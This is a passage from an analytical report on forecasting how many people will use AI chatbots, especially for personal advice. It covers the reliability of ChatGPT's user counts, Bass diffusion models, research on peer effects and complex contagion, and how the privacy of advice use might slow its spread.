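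Cheaper plans are a weaker explanation for the growth in weekly users. According to DoNews, OpenAI reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and over 9 million paying business users in February 2026. By December it had more than 100 million paying users in total, an increase of roughly 70%, while weekly users grew by a third. Most new subscribers had presumably been using the free version already, so a cheaper subscription would add to the weekly count only if its higher limits led occasional users to open the app more often.

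Growth in new countries is plausible too, since most people still don't use ChatGPT. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI was selling advertising in 89 countries by October, but that doesn't show where the extra users live. The school calendar might also have contributed to the September jump. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users during the northern summer holidays, and by late September students were back in class. Tutoring was about a tenth of ChatGPT's messages in 2025, so a seasonal swing wouldn't be surprising. But the holidays can't explain why growth was already slow the previous winter.

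It is also unclear how much the earlier slowdown reflected weaker interest in AI. In the United States, the surveys by Bick and colleagues showed no slump in the use of generative AI over the same winter and spring. A forecaster who took ChatGPT's slowdown as a sign that AI use was nearing its limit would therefore have been wrong about the United States, even if ChatGPT had never recovered. Some new users may have been choosing other products. The News in Data cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that Claude's mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, though many of those people probably use ChatGPT as well.

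User counts broken down by country and sign-up date would help separate these explanations. Expansion abroad would appear as new accounts in particular countries, while a useful new feature might bring back people who had signed up years earlier. A single worldwide total isn't enough to tell them apart, so it would be unwise to assume any one of them in a forecast for 2030.

### How reliable are the user counts?

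The jump from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in under two months deserves some suspicion. The News in Data points out that reports date the first billion anywhere from 6 August to a mid-August snapshot that OpenAI confirmed only on 8 September. Other outlets repeated the 1.2 billion figure in late autumn, so a reader could easily date it to November or December. A date at the start of December would imply growth of about 5% a month since August instead of 10 to 12%.

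The definition may have changed as well. According to BNN Bloomberg, OpenAI's statement on 31 July that it had more than a billion "active users" didn't specify weekly users, and it covered the programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Work as well as the main chatbot. A day earlier, Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reported from internal data that ChatGPT was still approaching a billion weekly users, months after OpenAI had planned to reach that number. In September OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could again include several products.

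Excluding people who use only Codex or ChatGPT Work would lower the total only slightly. The two products together had just over 35 million weekly users in September, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). Even if none of them used the ordinary chatbot, removing them would leave about 1.165 billion users, and growth since August would still be 9 to 10% a month. The logistic forecast fails whether or not they are included. If "collective" covers something beyond these products, the correction could be larger.

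OpenAI's count of weekly users can also exceed the number of people using ChatGPT, as the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues acknowledges. Radar Digital, citing a footnote in the study, explains that OpenAI counts logged-in users by account and logged-out visitors by browser cookie. Someone who uses both a work account and a personal one in the same week counts twice. So does someone who uses ChatGPT logged out on both a phone and a laptop, or who deletes their cookies and returns that week.

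Double counting does little harm to a growth forecast if the share of duplicates stays constant. If 10% of the total were always duplicates, the ceiling in people would be 10% lower than the ceiling in the reported count, and the growth rate would be the same. A change in the share distorts the forecast more, because it looks like growth or decline. It isn't clear when OpenAI began including logged-out visitors in its public figures, so part of the earlier growth could come from a broader count.

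Independent panels don't depend on how a company defines a user, but they extrapolate from a sample of devices. Sensor Tower's estimates for May 2026 were compatible with OpenAI's count for ChatGPT but well below Google's for Gemini. Panels are therefore more useful for checking changes in the number of users than the number itself. If a panel that kept its method constant showed no acceleration between August and September, a new definition would be the most likely explanation for the jump in OpenAI's count.

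Companies also announce user counts when they have something to celebrate. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion users in September and "more than 1.2 billion" about two months later. The count may have stalled, or it may have reached 1.29 billion while OpenAI waited for the next round number. OpenAI could also start publishing figures less often. Radar Digital cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has told staff to prioritize a financial measure over the number of active users.

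### Published Bass fits for AI

Few researchers have fitted diffusion curves to AI use. In *Toward a new AI winter*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) call the research on how AI spreads underdeveloped and list only a handful of quantitative studies. One of them applied the Bass model to American AI patents, but patents record what firms and universities invent, which may have little to do with how many people use chatbots. Another, at an American university, found that AI adoption was 2.34 times as fast as classical benchmarks. Data from one university's staff and students can't support such a precise figure for other groups.

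Roman and Bertolotti propose a model in which each technology follows a logistic curve whose ceiling rises as related technologies develop. Growth can therefore level off and then start again, which at least resembles what happened to ChatGPT. But they simulate ten imaginary technologies linked in a random network, and don't fit the equations to the user counts of any AI product.

*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) compares the Bass and logistic curves with an equation that adds two kinds of use. Use out of novelty fades with time, while use because the tool is helpful grows towards a limit. If the novelty wears off quickly enough, total use dips before it recovers, which neither standard curve allows. The idea suits chatbots well, since people can easily stop using them. However, the comparison uses data that the researchers generated themselves, so it can show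 how the equations behave, but not which one describes real users.

A *q* of 0.8 for AI isn't based on any identifiable set of user counts, but it matches ChatGPT's history tolerably well with a *p* of 0.03 and a ceiling of 2.7 billion. That curve gives 110 million users in November 2023, 438 million in February 2025 and 700 million in October 2025, compared with announced counts of 100, 400 and 800 million. But the *q* that fits depends heavily on the ceiling. The logistic fit, with a ceiling below 1 billion, requires a *q* of about 3 per year, while the curve with a ceiling of 5.3 billion uses 0.38. Van den Bulte and Lilien also found that the estimate of *q* falls as the estimated ceiling rises. A *q* quoted without its ceiling therefore gives little idea of how many people will use AI in 2030.

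## Do people take up AI because others around them do?

People take up AI to some extent because others do, but adoption curves and data on friendships exaggerate the effect. In experiments, parents were willing to pay over 60% more for a teenager's AI subscription if 80% of other teenagers used AI than if 20% did. Friends also influenced each other's choice of earlier products, although in one large study more than half of the apparent influence came from friends being alike. None of this research measured whether people start asking AI for personal advice because someone else does.

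The Bass model's coefficient of imitation, *q*, can't show whether influence is at work, however well the curve fits the user counts.

### Why friends adopt together

Suppose the supervisor in Leeds asks a chatbot about her job offer in June, and in July a friend at the warehouse asks one whether to retrain as an electrician. She may have told him how useful it was, which would be a peer effect. Or they may have become friends partly because both are restless and like new gadgets, which would be homophily, and each would have tried a chatbot anyway. Or the company may have announced redundancies in May, a shared cause that sent both looking for advice. A list of friendships and adoption dates isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

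Knowing who went first is of limited help. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that researchers generally can't separate homophily, contagion and the effects of people's own traits without strong assumptions. If restlessness brought the two friends together and also leads people to adopt early, her question in June is evidence that he is restless too, so it helps predict his question in July even if they never discuss chatbots. A researcher could compare only equally restless people, but would first have to measure restlessness and every other trait that affects both friendship and adoption.

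People who spend time around each other can have the same reasons to take up AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that people were much more likely to use generative AI at work if their occupation involved tasks it could help with, even after the researchers controlled for skills, computer use, industry and employer characteristics. Colleagues often do similar jobs, so two translators in the same office could both take up AI without either noticing that the other had.

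Asking people how many of their peers use AI doesn't show whether those peers influence them. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at an American liberal arts college guessed on average that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and the groups that used AI more also guessed higher. Believing that others use AI may encourage students to start, but using it may also lead them to assume that others do. The researchers say they can't determine which way the causation runs.

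### An S-curve without any influence

Adoption can follow an S-curve even if people don't influence each other. This can happen simply because people differ in what they require of a product and the product steadily gets better or cheaper.

Imagine a town of 1,000 adults who never talk to each other about chatbots. Each adult starts asking chatbots for personal advice once chatbot quality reaches that person's minimum. These minimums follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, and chatbot quality rises by 10 points a year.

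| Year | Chatbot quality | Adopters so far | New adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 40 | 159 | 136 |
| 3 | 50 | 500 | 341 |
| 4 | 60 | 841 | 341 |
| 5 | 70 | 977 | 136 |

A logistic curve through years 2, 3 and 4 has a *q* of about 1.7 per year, more than four times the usual average of 0.38. There was no word of mouth, but a forecaster could easily take this *q* as evidence that it was strong.

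The mistake would show up once chatbots stopped improving. If they stayed at 40 points after year 2, adoption would stay at 159 people, while the logistic curve would predict 500 a year later. If people were copying each other, adoption would keep growing without further improvement.

Falling prices have the same effect when incomes differ. Suppose households buy a television as soon as it costs less than 2% of their annual income. Few households are very rich and many are near the middle, so as the price falls steadily, a few households buy first, then many, and then the poorer ones that remain. For a free chatbot, differences in need and trust probably matter more than differences in income.

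Van den Bulte and Stremersch tested what *q* measures in their 2004 meta-analysis, *Social Contagion and Income Heterogeneity in New Product Diffusion*. They compared Bass estimates for consumer durables across countries, using the ratio of *q* to *p*, which determines how pronounced the S-shape is. The ratio was higher in countries with more unequal incomes, as expected if the curves partly reflected richer households buying first. It also varied with national culture in ways that fit imitation. Comparing countries can't isolate either cause, but the results are good reason to treat *q* as a mixture of influence and differences between people.

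### How much of the contagion is similarity?

*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) estimated how much homophily can inflate apparent influence. The study followed 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messaging service in the months after the company launched Yahoo! Go, a mobile app for news and other content, in July 2007. More than half a million of them adopted the app.

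Adoption looked contagious at first. The share of adopters among a person's contacts was five times as high for adopters as for non-adopters. Friends also adopted within two days of each other much more often than they would have with randomly shuffled adoption dates.

The researchers then used 46 characteristics, including age, location, type of phone and the kinds of web page people read, to estimate each person's chance of having a friend who had adopted the app. They paired each person who had such a friend with someone who was equally likely to have one but didn't. If the people with adopter friends were still more likely to take up the app, influence was a possible reason.

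In the first two-week comparison, people with at least one adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as people picked at random, and about three times as likely as their matches. For people with four or more adopter friends, the random comparison gave an estimate seven times as large as the matched one. The paper describes this range, from about three to seven times, as an overestimate of 300 to 700%.

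Over the whole period, homophily explained just over half of the adoption among people with at least one adopter friend. The remaining 49.8% is an upper limit for influence, because matching only accounts for characteristics the researchers measured and others correlated with them. If two friends saw the same advertisement, for example, one could still appear to have influenced the other. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, later used machine learning to infer people's preferences from what they had adopted before. Matching on those preferences lowered the apparent effect of peers significantly more than matching on observable characteristics.

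The bias was worst at the start, when adopters were most similar to one another. Friendship patterns in early data on AI use are therefore likely to exaggerate influence more than those in later data.

Yahoo! Go, like an AI advisor, did not become more useful to a person when their friends joined. Aral and colleagues suspected that influence works differently for products that become more useful as friends join.

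### What happened when a friend's phone broke

Matching can't control for unmeasured traits. A random event avoids this problem if it makes one person adopt and affects their friend only through that adoption. Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Effects in Product Adoption*, identified such events from public Facebook posts by people who had broken or lost their phones.

They used a machine-learning classifier to find about 65,000 of these posts a week. Roughly 9% of the people who posted one got a new phone that week, compared with just under 1% of users in an ordinary week. The researchers then checked whether the posters' friends became more likely to buy a phone too. The main sample covered American users aged 18 to 65 over four weeks in May 2016. It had about 329 million observations, each covering one user for one week.

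If 1,000 people break their phones, they buy roughly 80 more phones that week than they otherwise would. If their friends then buy about six extra phones, each of the 80 extra purchases has caused about 0.08 more. This estimate is valid only if a broken phone affects friends solely through the replacement, so the researchers controlled for how often a user's friends posted about lost phones and for the kinds of friends the user had. They also found no sign that friends tended to break their phones at the same time, or that users were buying more phones in the weeks before a friend's accident.

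One friend's purchase raised a user's chance of buying a phone the following week by 0.040 percentage points, or about 4% of the usual chance. A second natural experiment, based on friends whose two-year phone contracts were coming up for renewal, gave 0.022 points, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Over four months, one friend's purchase raised the chance of buying by a total of 0.6 points, compared with a usual chance of 14.8%. Purchases stayed higher for ten months, so people were not just buying phones they would have bought a little later.

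After detailed controls, the ordinary correlation was 0.032 points, close to both causal estimates. Bailey and colleagues compared users of the same age group, sex, education and state who had the same phone. The simple comparison in the Yahoo study had no controls, which may explain why similarity inflated it several times over. Bailey and colleagues caution that people who post about a broken phone and replace it straight away may be unusually influential. If so, the correlation could still overstate the average person's influence.

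The effect was more than twice as large for a user's 25 closest friends as for other friends, and more than twice as large for friends in the same zip code. It was also larger for little-known brands than for iPhones. The researchers take this as a sign that people learn about phones from friends, because there is more to learn about an unfamiliar brand. Personal advice from AI is also unfamiliar to many people, so a close friend's account of it could well be persuasive. However, a conversation with ChatGPT about a marriage is much easier for friends to miss than a new phone.

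### Parents who fear their children will fall behind

The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), later published in PNAS as *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*. The first of its two main experiments involved 993 parents of teenagers in the United States. The second involved 999 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

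Each parent stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. They answered separately for scenarios in which 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told parents that one in 100 of them would win a prize. A winner would get the subscription if their stated value was higher than a randomly drawn cash bonus, and the cash otherwise. Under this rule, a parent who exaggerates risks getting the subscription when they would have preferred the cash.

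Willingness to pay averaged about $23 and rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point rise in other teenagers' use. It was therefore roughly $17 in the 20% scenario and $28 in the 80% scenario.

This could be social learning, if parents conclude that a popular tool must be good. It could also be social pressure, if they think no better of the tool but worry that their child will fall behind classmates who use it. Bursztyn and colleagues favour pressure for several reasons:

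- **Support for a ban.** If parents were learning that AI is good for students, they should become less keen on banning it as more teenagers use it. In a third experiment with 200 parents, support for a ban was about the same whether they imagined 20% or 80% of teenagers using AI.
- **Perceived quality.** In a fourth experiment, the researchers told 674 parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The two groups rated the quality of Claude Pro, the subscription from the main experiments, almost equally. Their support for a ban didn't differ significantly either.
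- **Parents' own explanations.** Some parents in the first experiment wanted AI banned for students but let their own teenager use it. When the researchers asked them why, the most common kind of answer, from 20% of them, was about keeping up with other children.

The first experiment also told about half the parents that high-school students who had studied with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20% lower in a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on skills, and 57% of them wanted it banned for all students, compared with 44% of the others. But they were willing to pay just as much for it as the others. This fits a rat race, in which each parent would prefer that no child used AI but doesn't want their own child to be the only one without it.

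The case that parents are responding to pressure rather than learning is reasonable but not conclusive. The last experiment moved parents' beliefs about the share of teenagers who use AI by only 15 percentage points. At $1.83 per 10 points, that would raise willingness to pay by less than $3, so a small improvement in perceived quality, which the study could easily have missed, might be enough to explain it. Support for a ban is also an indirect measure of learning, since a parent can think a tool works very well and still want schools to forbid it.

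The finding that warnings don't reduce demand is less robust. In the second experiment, which left out a message about AI's short-run benefits, the same warning lowered parents' willingness to pay by about $4. It also weakened their response to other teenagers' use, from $2.09 to $1.41 per 10 points.

The exact size of the peer effect is also in doubt. Each parent gave a price for all four scenarios, so some may have raised their answers because a rising series looked sensible. The researchers think this is unlikely, because support for a ban didn't change with the number of users. But each parent in the ban experiments saw only one percentage, so there was no series to complete. About half of those who took the comprehension check also failed it and couldn't continue, and nearly all the remaining parents already used AI.

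### Microsoft engineers and their managers

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined actual use rather than intention to pay. The three researchers, who all work at Microsoft, studied software engineers' use of Copilot CLI there between January and April 2026. Copilot CLI is an AI coding tool operated by typing commands.

For each week, the researchers recorded whether an engineer's colleagues had used the tool in the previous 14 days, and estimated how this was related to the odds that the engineer would open it for the first time. Engineers who tried the tool counted as having kept it if they used it on at least five of the first 14 days.

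| Colleagues who used the tool | Odds of trying it | Odds of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct manager | +82% | +22% |
| More than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| At least a quarter of the engineers who regularly exchange code reviews with them | +54% | Similar increase |

How much a rise in odds changes a probability depends on the starting probability. If 5% of engineers would otherwise try the tool in a given week, 82% higher odds mean that 8.7% try it. If half would otherwise keep it, 22% higher odds mean that 55% do. So the manager's association with keeping the tool is weaker in odds, but not necessarily smaller in percentage points.

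The smaller figure for keeping the tool may also partly reflect who tries it. Engineers who start without encouragement are probably keener than those who start because their manager did. That would make the second group look less likely to continue, even if having a manager who uses the tool helps people keep using it.

The study is observational, as managers weren't randomly assigned to use Copilot CLI. The researchers compared engineers within the same week and broad division, and adjusted for seniority, years at the company and earlier coding activity. But a manager and an engineer may both start using the tool because their team has begun a project that suits it, or because someone more senior has told the whole team to. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate peer influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. They still write in their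 summary that first use "spread primarily through social networks", which is a stronger claim than the design supports.

An engineer's use of AI was most strongly associated with use in the wider group under the same manager's manager, which includes many people the engineer may rarely work with. Use among people who review each other's code predicted less, even though they have much more direct contact. One might expect the opposite if conversations between colleagues were the main cause. A shared project, training session or instruction would explain the pattern at least as well, although a larger group's use may also be a better sign of what is normal in the department.

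### The social multiplier

If influence is real, a push from outside the group brings in more people than it reaches directly. Let *b* be the number of further adopters that each new adopter causes on average. If an advertisement or a new feature brings in 100 people, they bring in 100*b* more, who bring in 100*b*², and so on. As long as *b* is less than 1, the total is

100 × (1 + *b* + *b*² + …) = 100 / (1 − *b*)

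so the push has 1/(1 − *b*) times its direct effect.

The parents' experiments allow a rough guess at *b*. If willingness to pay were spread evenly between $0 and $60, each $1 interval would contain about 1.7% of parents. A 10-point rise in other teenagers' use adds $1.83 to willingness to pay, which would lift about 3% of parents above any given price in that range. Ten more users in every 100 would then lead to three more, so *b* would be about 0.3.

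Suppose the same value applied to chatbot use, and an employer's training course persuaded 100 adults in a town to start using one. They would bring in 30 more, who would bring in nine, then about three, and the total would approach 143. If similar people just tended to adopt at the same time, without influencing each other, the course would not produce the extra 43.

Mistaking similarity for influence can make the result of this calculation far too high. Someone who estimated *b* at 0.75 from a correlation would expect a push to have four times its direct effect. If the correlation overstated influence threefold, as in the simpler Yahoo comparison, the true *b* would be 0.25 and the push would have only 1.33 times its direct effect.

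The size of the effect also depends on how long after a purchase it is measured. Bailey and colleagues estimate that each phone purchase leads to 0.08 more in the following week, a multiplier of 1.09. But over four months, a purchase raised each friend's chance of buying by 0.6 percentage points. The buyers had about 258 friends on average, so each purchase led to roughly 1.5 more, or 2.5 in total, partly because friends also influence each other during those months. This total is probably too high for the average buyer if people who replace a broken phone right away are unusually influential.

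The formula works best for small, early pushes. It assumes that *b* stays constant, but each new user has fewer people left to persuade as adoption approaches its ceiling. With a *b* of 1 or more, the sum has no limit, but in practice growth would stop when the group ran out of potential users. The formula also leaves out people who quit or warn others off, and it treats every exposure as equally persuasive, whereas in threshold models a person acts only after enough others have.

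### Does this carry over to personal advice?

The evidence from schools and workplaces is fairly relevant to whether people use an assistant at all. A teenager whose parents buy a subscription to help with algebra then has a chatbot at hand when a friendship goes wrong. Bick and colleagues found a link between adoption at work and use outside it, which is consistent with this. Peer effects can therefore increase the number of people able to ask an assistant for advice, even if nobody influences anyone's decision to ask.

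Competition is a much weaker reason to use AI for most advice than for schoolwork. Pupils compete for grades, so a child without a chatbot can look worse if classmates use one, but a person who asks ChatGPT about a rash doesn't put their neighbours at a disadvantage. Careers are the main exception, and they made up about a quarter of the requests for guidance that Anthropic counted. Someone who believes that rival applicants are preparing for interviews with AI, or that colleagues are using it to negotiate their pay, has a similar reason to use it.

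Microsoft's results probably carry over even less to life advice. An employer can buy a workplace tool, demonstrate it and tell people to use it, and colleagues can see the resulting work. Managers are unlikely to tell employees to consult Copilot about personal matters such as a divorce.

Learning from friends seems the more plausible way for people to start using AI for advice about health, money or relationships. The phone study suggests that people learn most from those close to them and about products they don't know well. But friends would have to mention that they use AI for such advice, and people may mention a new phone much more readily than a conversation with an AI about debt.

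For a forecast of advice use, a reasonable working range for *b* is 0 to 0.3, which gives a multiplier of 1 to about 1.4. This range is a judgement, because the closest AI experiment concerned a paid subscription for schoolwork. An AI company could get a better estimate by offering to show randomly chosen users how to ask for personal advice, then checking months later whether their friends had started asking too. The company would need to know who those friends were, as Facebook did, but chatbot companies usually lack that information.

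## Does a private habit spread like a visible one?

A private habit probably spreads more slowly than a visible one, though the delay may be modest. If people notice only half of the advice use around them, new adoptions on a Bass curve with average coefficients peak 8.4 years after launch instead of 6.2. News stories and shared screenshots could offset much of that delay. Privacy also makes the habit easier to start, because nobody else has to know. The size of these effects is mostly guesswork, since nobody seems to have measured how much of this use other people see.

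### Simple contagion and the reproduction number

The simplest epidemic model divides a population into people who are susceptible to a disease and people who are infected, and the infected stay infectious for good. Let *I* be the infected share, and let β be the number of people each infected person infects per year while almost everyone else is still susceptible. The infected share then grows at a rate of

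β*I*(1 − *I*)

When *p* is zero, the Bass model becomes *qF*(1 − *F*), which is the same equation with *q* in place of β. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to user counts therefore treats the habit as an infection from which nobody recovers. Both equations assume that everyone mixes with everyone else and that a single contact can be enough for transmission, which is called simple contagion.

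The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model adds recovery. If *S* is the susceptible share and infected people recover at a rate of γ per year, the infected share changes by

β*SI* − γ*I*

At the start, *S* is close to 1, so the disease spreads only if β/γ is greater than 1. This ratio is the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects in a fully susceptible population.

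Suppose each person who asks a chatbot for advice initially brings in 0.38 others a year, and 20% of users stop each year. The average user then stays for five years and brings in 1.9 others, so the habit spreads by itself. If other people notice only half of the use, the average user brings in 0.95 others, and the habit slowly dies out unless something besides word of mouth keeps bringing people in.

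In the Bass model, *q* represents word of mouth and *p* represents everything else that leads people to adopt. The ordinary model assumes nobody quits, so low visibility only delays adoption. When people can quit, low visibility also lowers long-run use. With *p* at 0.03 and former users free to return, halving *q* from 0.38 to 0.19 lowers long-run use from 54% of the ceiling to 31%.

In the social multiplier, *b* is the number of further adopters each new adopter causes, so it is also a reproduction number. The working range for advice use was 0 to 0.3, far below 1. If that range is right, most people start asking AI for advice for reasons other than the influence of earlier adopters, and visibility matters much less. Halving *b* from 0.3 to 0.15 would lower the multiplier only from about 1.4 to 1.2.

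### When one example isn't enough

One contact can pass on a cold, but people may want to see several others do something risky or embarrassing before they try it. Spread that requires contact with several adopters is called complex contagion. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the classic illustration in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each.

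The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join. The two crowds are almost identical, so the outcome is poor evidence of what their members wanted.

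In general, let *G*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by step *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *G*[*r*(*t*)]

and the process stops when a step brings in nobody new.

Granovetter defined a threshold as the share of the group a person would have to *see* join, so visibility is part of the model. If people can see only half of those who have joined, *r*(*t*) on the right-hand side becomes *r*(*t*)/2. In the original crowd, two people would have to riot before anyone saw one, so the riot would again end after the first broken window.

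This fragility partly comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a spread of thresholds chosen to make the outcome especially sensitive to small differences. When the simulated people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. When they acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time, participation rose to nearly 100% across the groups, although groups of ten remained unpredictable.

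Many people, such as a man with chest pain at 3 a.m. and nobody to call, will ask a chatbot for advice regardless of what others do. A gap in people's thresholds (the number of others who must adopt the habit before they do) is therefore unlikely to stop it from spreading across a whole country, though it could in a small, close-knit community.

People may not need to see several others use AI for advice before they try it themselves. Rioting gets safer as the crowd grows, because the police can't arrest everyone, but asking an AI about a rash is no safer when others do it too. Someone who dislikes the answer has lost only a few minutes. Privacy hides the examples that would persuade people, but it also reduces the embarrassment that would make them wait for examples.

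### Centola's health forum

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested whether repeated exposure helps a real behaviour spread. He recruited 1,528 people through health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Whenever someone registered for a particular online health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to join. Nobody outside the experiment knew about the forum, so advertising and outside friends could not have influenced anyone.

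Centola randomly assigned participants to two kinds of network. In the clustered networks, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies, so someone who had received one invitation was likely to receive another. In the random networks, buddies rarely knew each other, so news of the forum could reach distant parts of the network sooner, but people received fewer repeat invitations. He ran six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each, for three weeks.

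In the clustered networks, an average of 54% of people joined the forum, compared with 38% in the random ones, and membership spread more than four times as fast. If one invitation had been enough, the random networks should have done better. A second invitation made people significantly more likely to register. A third added less, and further invitations had no significant effect.

People who joined after several invitations were also more likely to return to the forum. Fewer than 15% of those who received one invitation did, compared with more than 30% of those who received two and 40% of those who received three. Reinforcement may have made them more committed, or they may have found more to read, because participants wrote most of the forum's content and these people joined later, when more of their buddies were already members.

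Later simulations suggest that clustered networks do not usually have an advantage. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, gave each simulated person a low chance of adopting at first and a higher one after contact with enough adopters. For most combinations of the two chances, random networks spread the behaviour at least as far as clustered ones. Even under the most favourable conditions, clustered networks had a 5% advantage in only 22% of combinations.

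Wan and colleagues also varied how long people stay influential after adopting. A new profile picture remains visible for weeks, while a "like" soon disappears under newer posts. Shorter influence reduced the spread in both kinds of network. Using AI for advice is probably closer to the "like". The supervisor in Leeds, for example, might tell a friend only once that a chatbot helped her decide about the job.

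Centola's participants also could not adopt in private, because an email announced every registration. ChatGPT doesn't notify a user's friends when she asks for advice about her marriage. The experiment is good evidence that repeated exposure can matter, but people who ask AI for advice may rarely expose others to the habit.

### How hidden is advice use?

Many people tell chatbots things they keep from other people. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The company polled 1,944 American adults through an online panel in June 2026, according to CyberInsider. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in the result, but 39% of the companion group in the Elon survey reported something similar. One of them wrote to Rainie and Husser that they had talked to ChatGPT,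 but never to friends, about arguing with a boyfriend over how often to have sex.

People can keep secret what they ask an AI about without hiding that they use it for advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an argument could tell every friend that it is good on relationships without saying what the argument was about. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people hide that they ask for advice.

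The closest evidence on people hiding their AI use concerns romantic companions. Leodex's *Study* describes a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were in relationships. Half of the regular companion users in committed relationships hid their use at least partly from their partners, and nearly 30% said their partner knew nothing about it. People are presumably much more reluctant to mention an AI romantic companion than a question about a pension, so half is probably too high an estimate for AI advice in general.

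Asking a chatbot for some kinds of advice seems to carry a stigma. Americans are more likely to say chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, although many are unsure (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Someone who expects that reaction may keep quiet about it. The survey question didn't cover careers, money or physical illness, where people may be less critical.

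Young Europeans seem fairly open with both chatbots and people. In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, 51% thought it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends, 61% for parents and 37% for psychologists (Insurance Journal, 2026). If most of them can talk to friends about such problems, they could easily mention in those conversations that they asked a chatbot.

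None of these surveys reports how people first came to ask an AI for advice. A pollster could ask what prompted the first request and offer answers such as a friend, a news story, or already having the app open for something else. The results would be more useful to forecasters than another measure of secrecy.

### What low visibility does to the Bass curve

Suppose influence is proportional to the share of use that others see, and full visibility gives the average *q* of 0.38. The table keeps *p* at 0.03.

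| Share of use that others see | *q* | Years until new adoptions peak | Years until half of eventual adopters have joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| 25% | 0.095 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| None | 0 | At launch | 23.1 |

The last column is a safer guide to the speed of adoption than the date of the peak. As *q* gets very small, the peak moves back towards the launch date because a steady trickle of adopters is largest on the first day, not because adoption is faster.

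Halving *q* probably overstates the delay. Part of the average *q* reflects differences between people, such as income, and hiding a habit doesn't change those. If influence accounts for only half of *q*, hiding half of the use lowers *q* to 0.285 and moves the peak to 7.1 years. Many of the older products in the average were also household goods that only visitors saw, so they were partly hidden too.

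Publicity can also compensate for hidden use, because news coverage of people who ask chatbots for advice would raise *p*. Doubling *p* to 0.06 almost exactly offsets the effect of halving *q*, so half of the eventual adopters again join within 6.6 years.

Publicity probably cannot do that much. Henley (2026), in *You probably use AI because your colleagues use AI*, summarises Rogers's view that mass communication raises awareness but that watching a trusted person use something successfully is much more persuasive. But Henley also notes that Google posts a newsletter about programming tools in its toilets, and researchers found that the newsletter got developers to try the tools. People mostly use these tools on their own screens, as they do chatbots.

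Screenshots fall somewhere between news and word of mouth. If 100 people ask a chatbot for advice, 50 might each tell one friend, and five might each post a screenshot that 200 people see. The conversations would reach 50 people and the screenshots up to 1,000. The screenshots matter far more if one example is enough to persuade someone, but they may achieve very little if people need to hear from several friends they trust. People also share chatbot answers that are absurd or alarming, which could put others off, and *p* doesn't allow for that.

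### The forecast that Facebook would empty

The best-known attempt to forecast the end of an online habit with an epidemic model failed badly. In January 2014 two Princeton graduate students predicted that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, changed the SIR model so that leaving was contagious as well as joining. If *S* is the share who might join, *I* the share who use the network, and *R* the share who have left or refuse to join, then

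rate of joining = β*SI*

rate of leaving = ν*IR*

where ν measures how strongly former users draw others away. Cannarella and Spechler used weekly Google searches for a network's name as a stand-in for its users. On searches for MySpace, a network that had already risen and collapsed, their version had 75% less squared error than the standard SIR model. They then fitted it to searches for "Facebook", which had started to fall after 2012, and extended the curve.

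Every network in the model eventually declines, as Cannarella and Spechler acknowledged. As long as some people have left and some remain, ν*IR* is positive, so the number of former users keeps growing. The data could affect only when the decline happened and how fast. In the best fit, a starting share of about two in a million who had left or refused to join was enough to empty the network.

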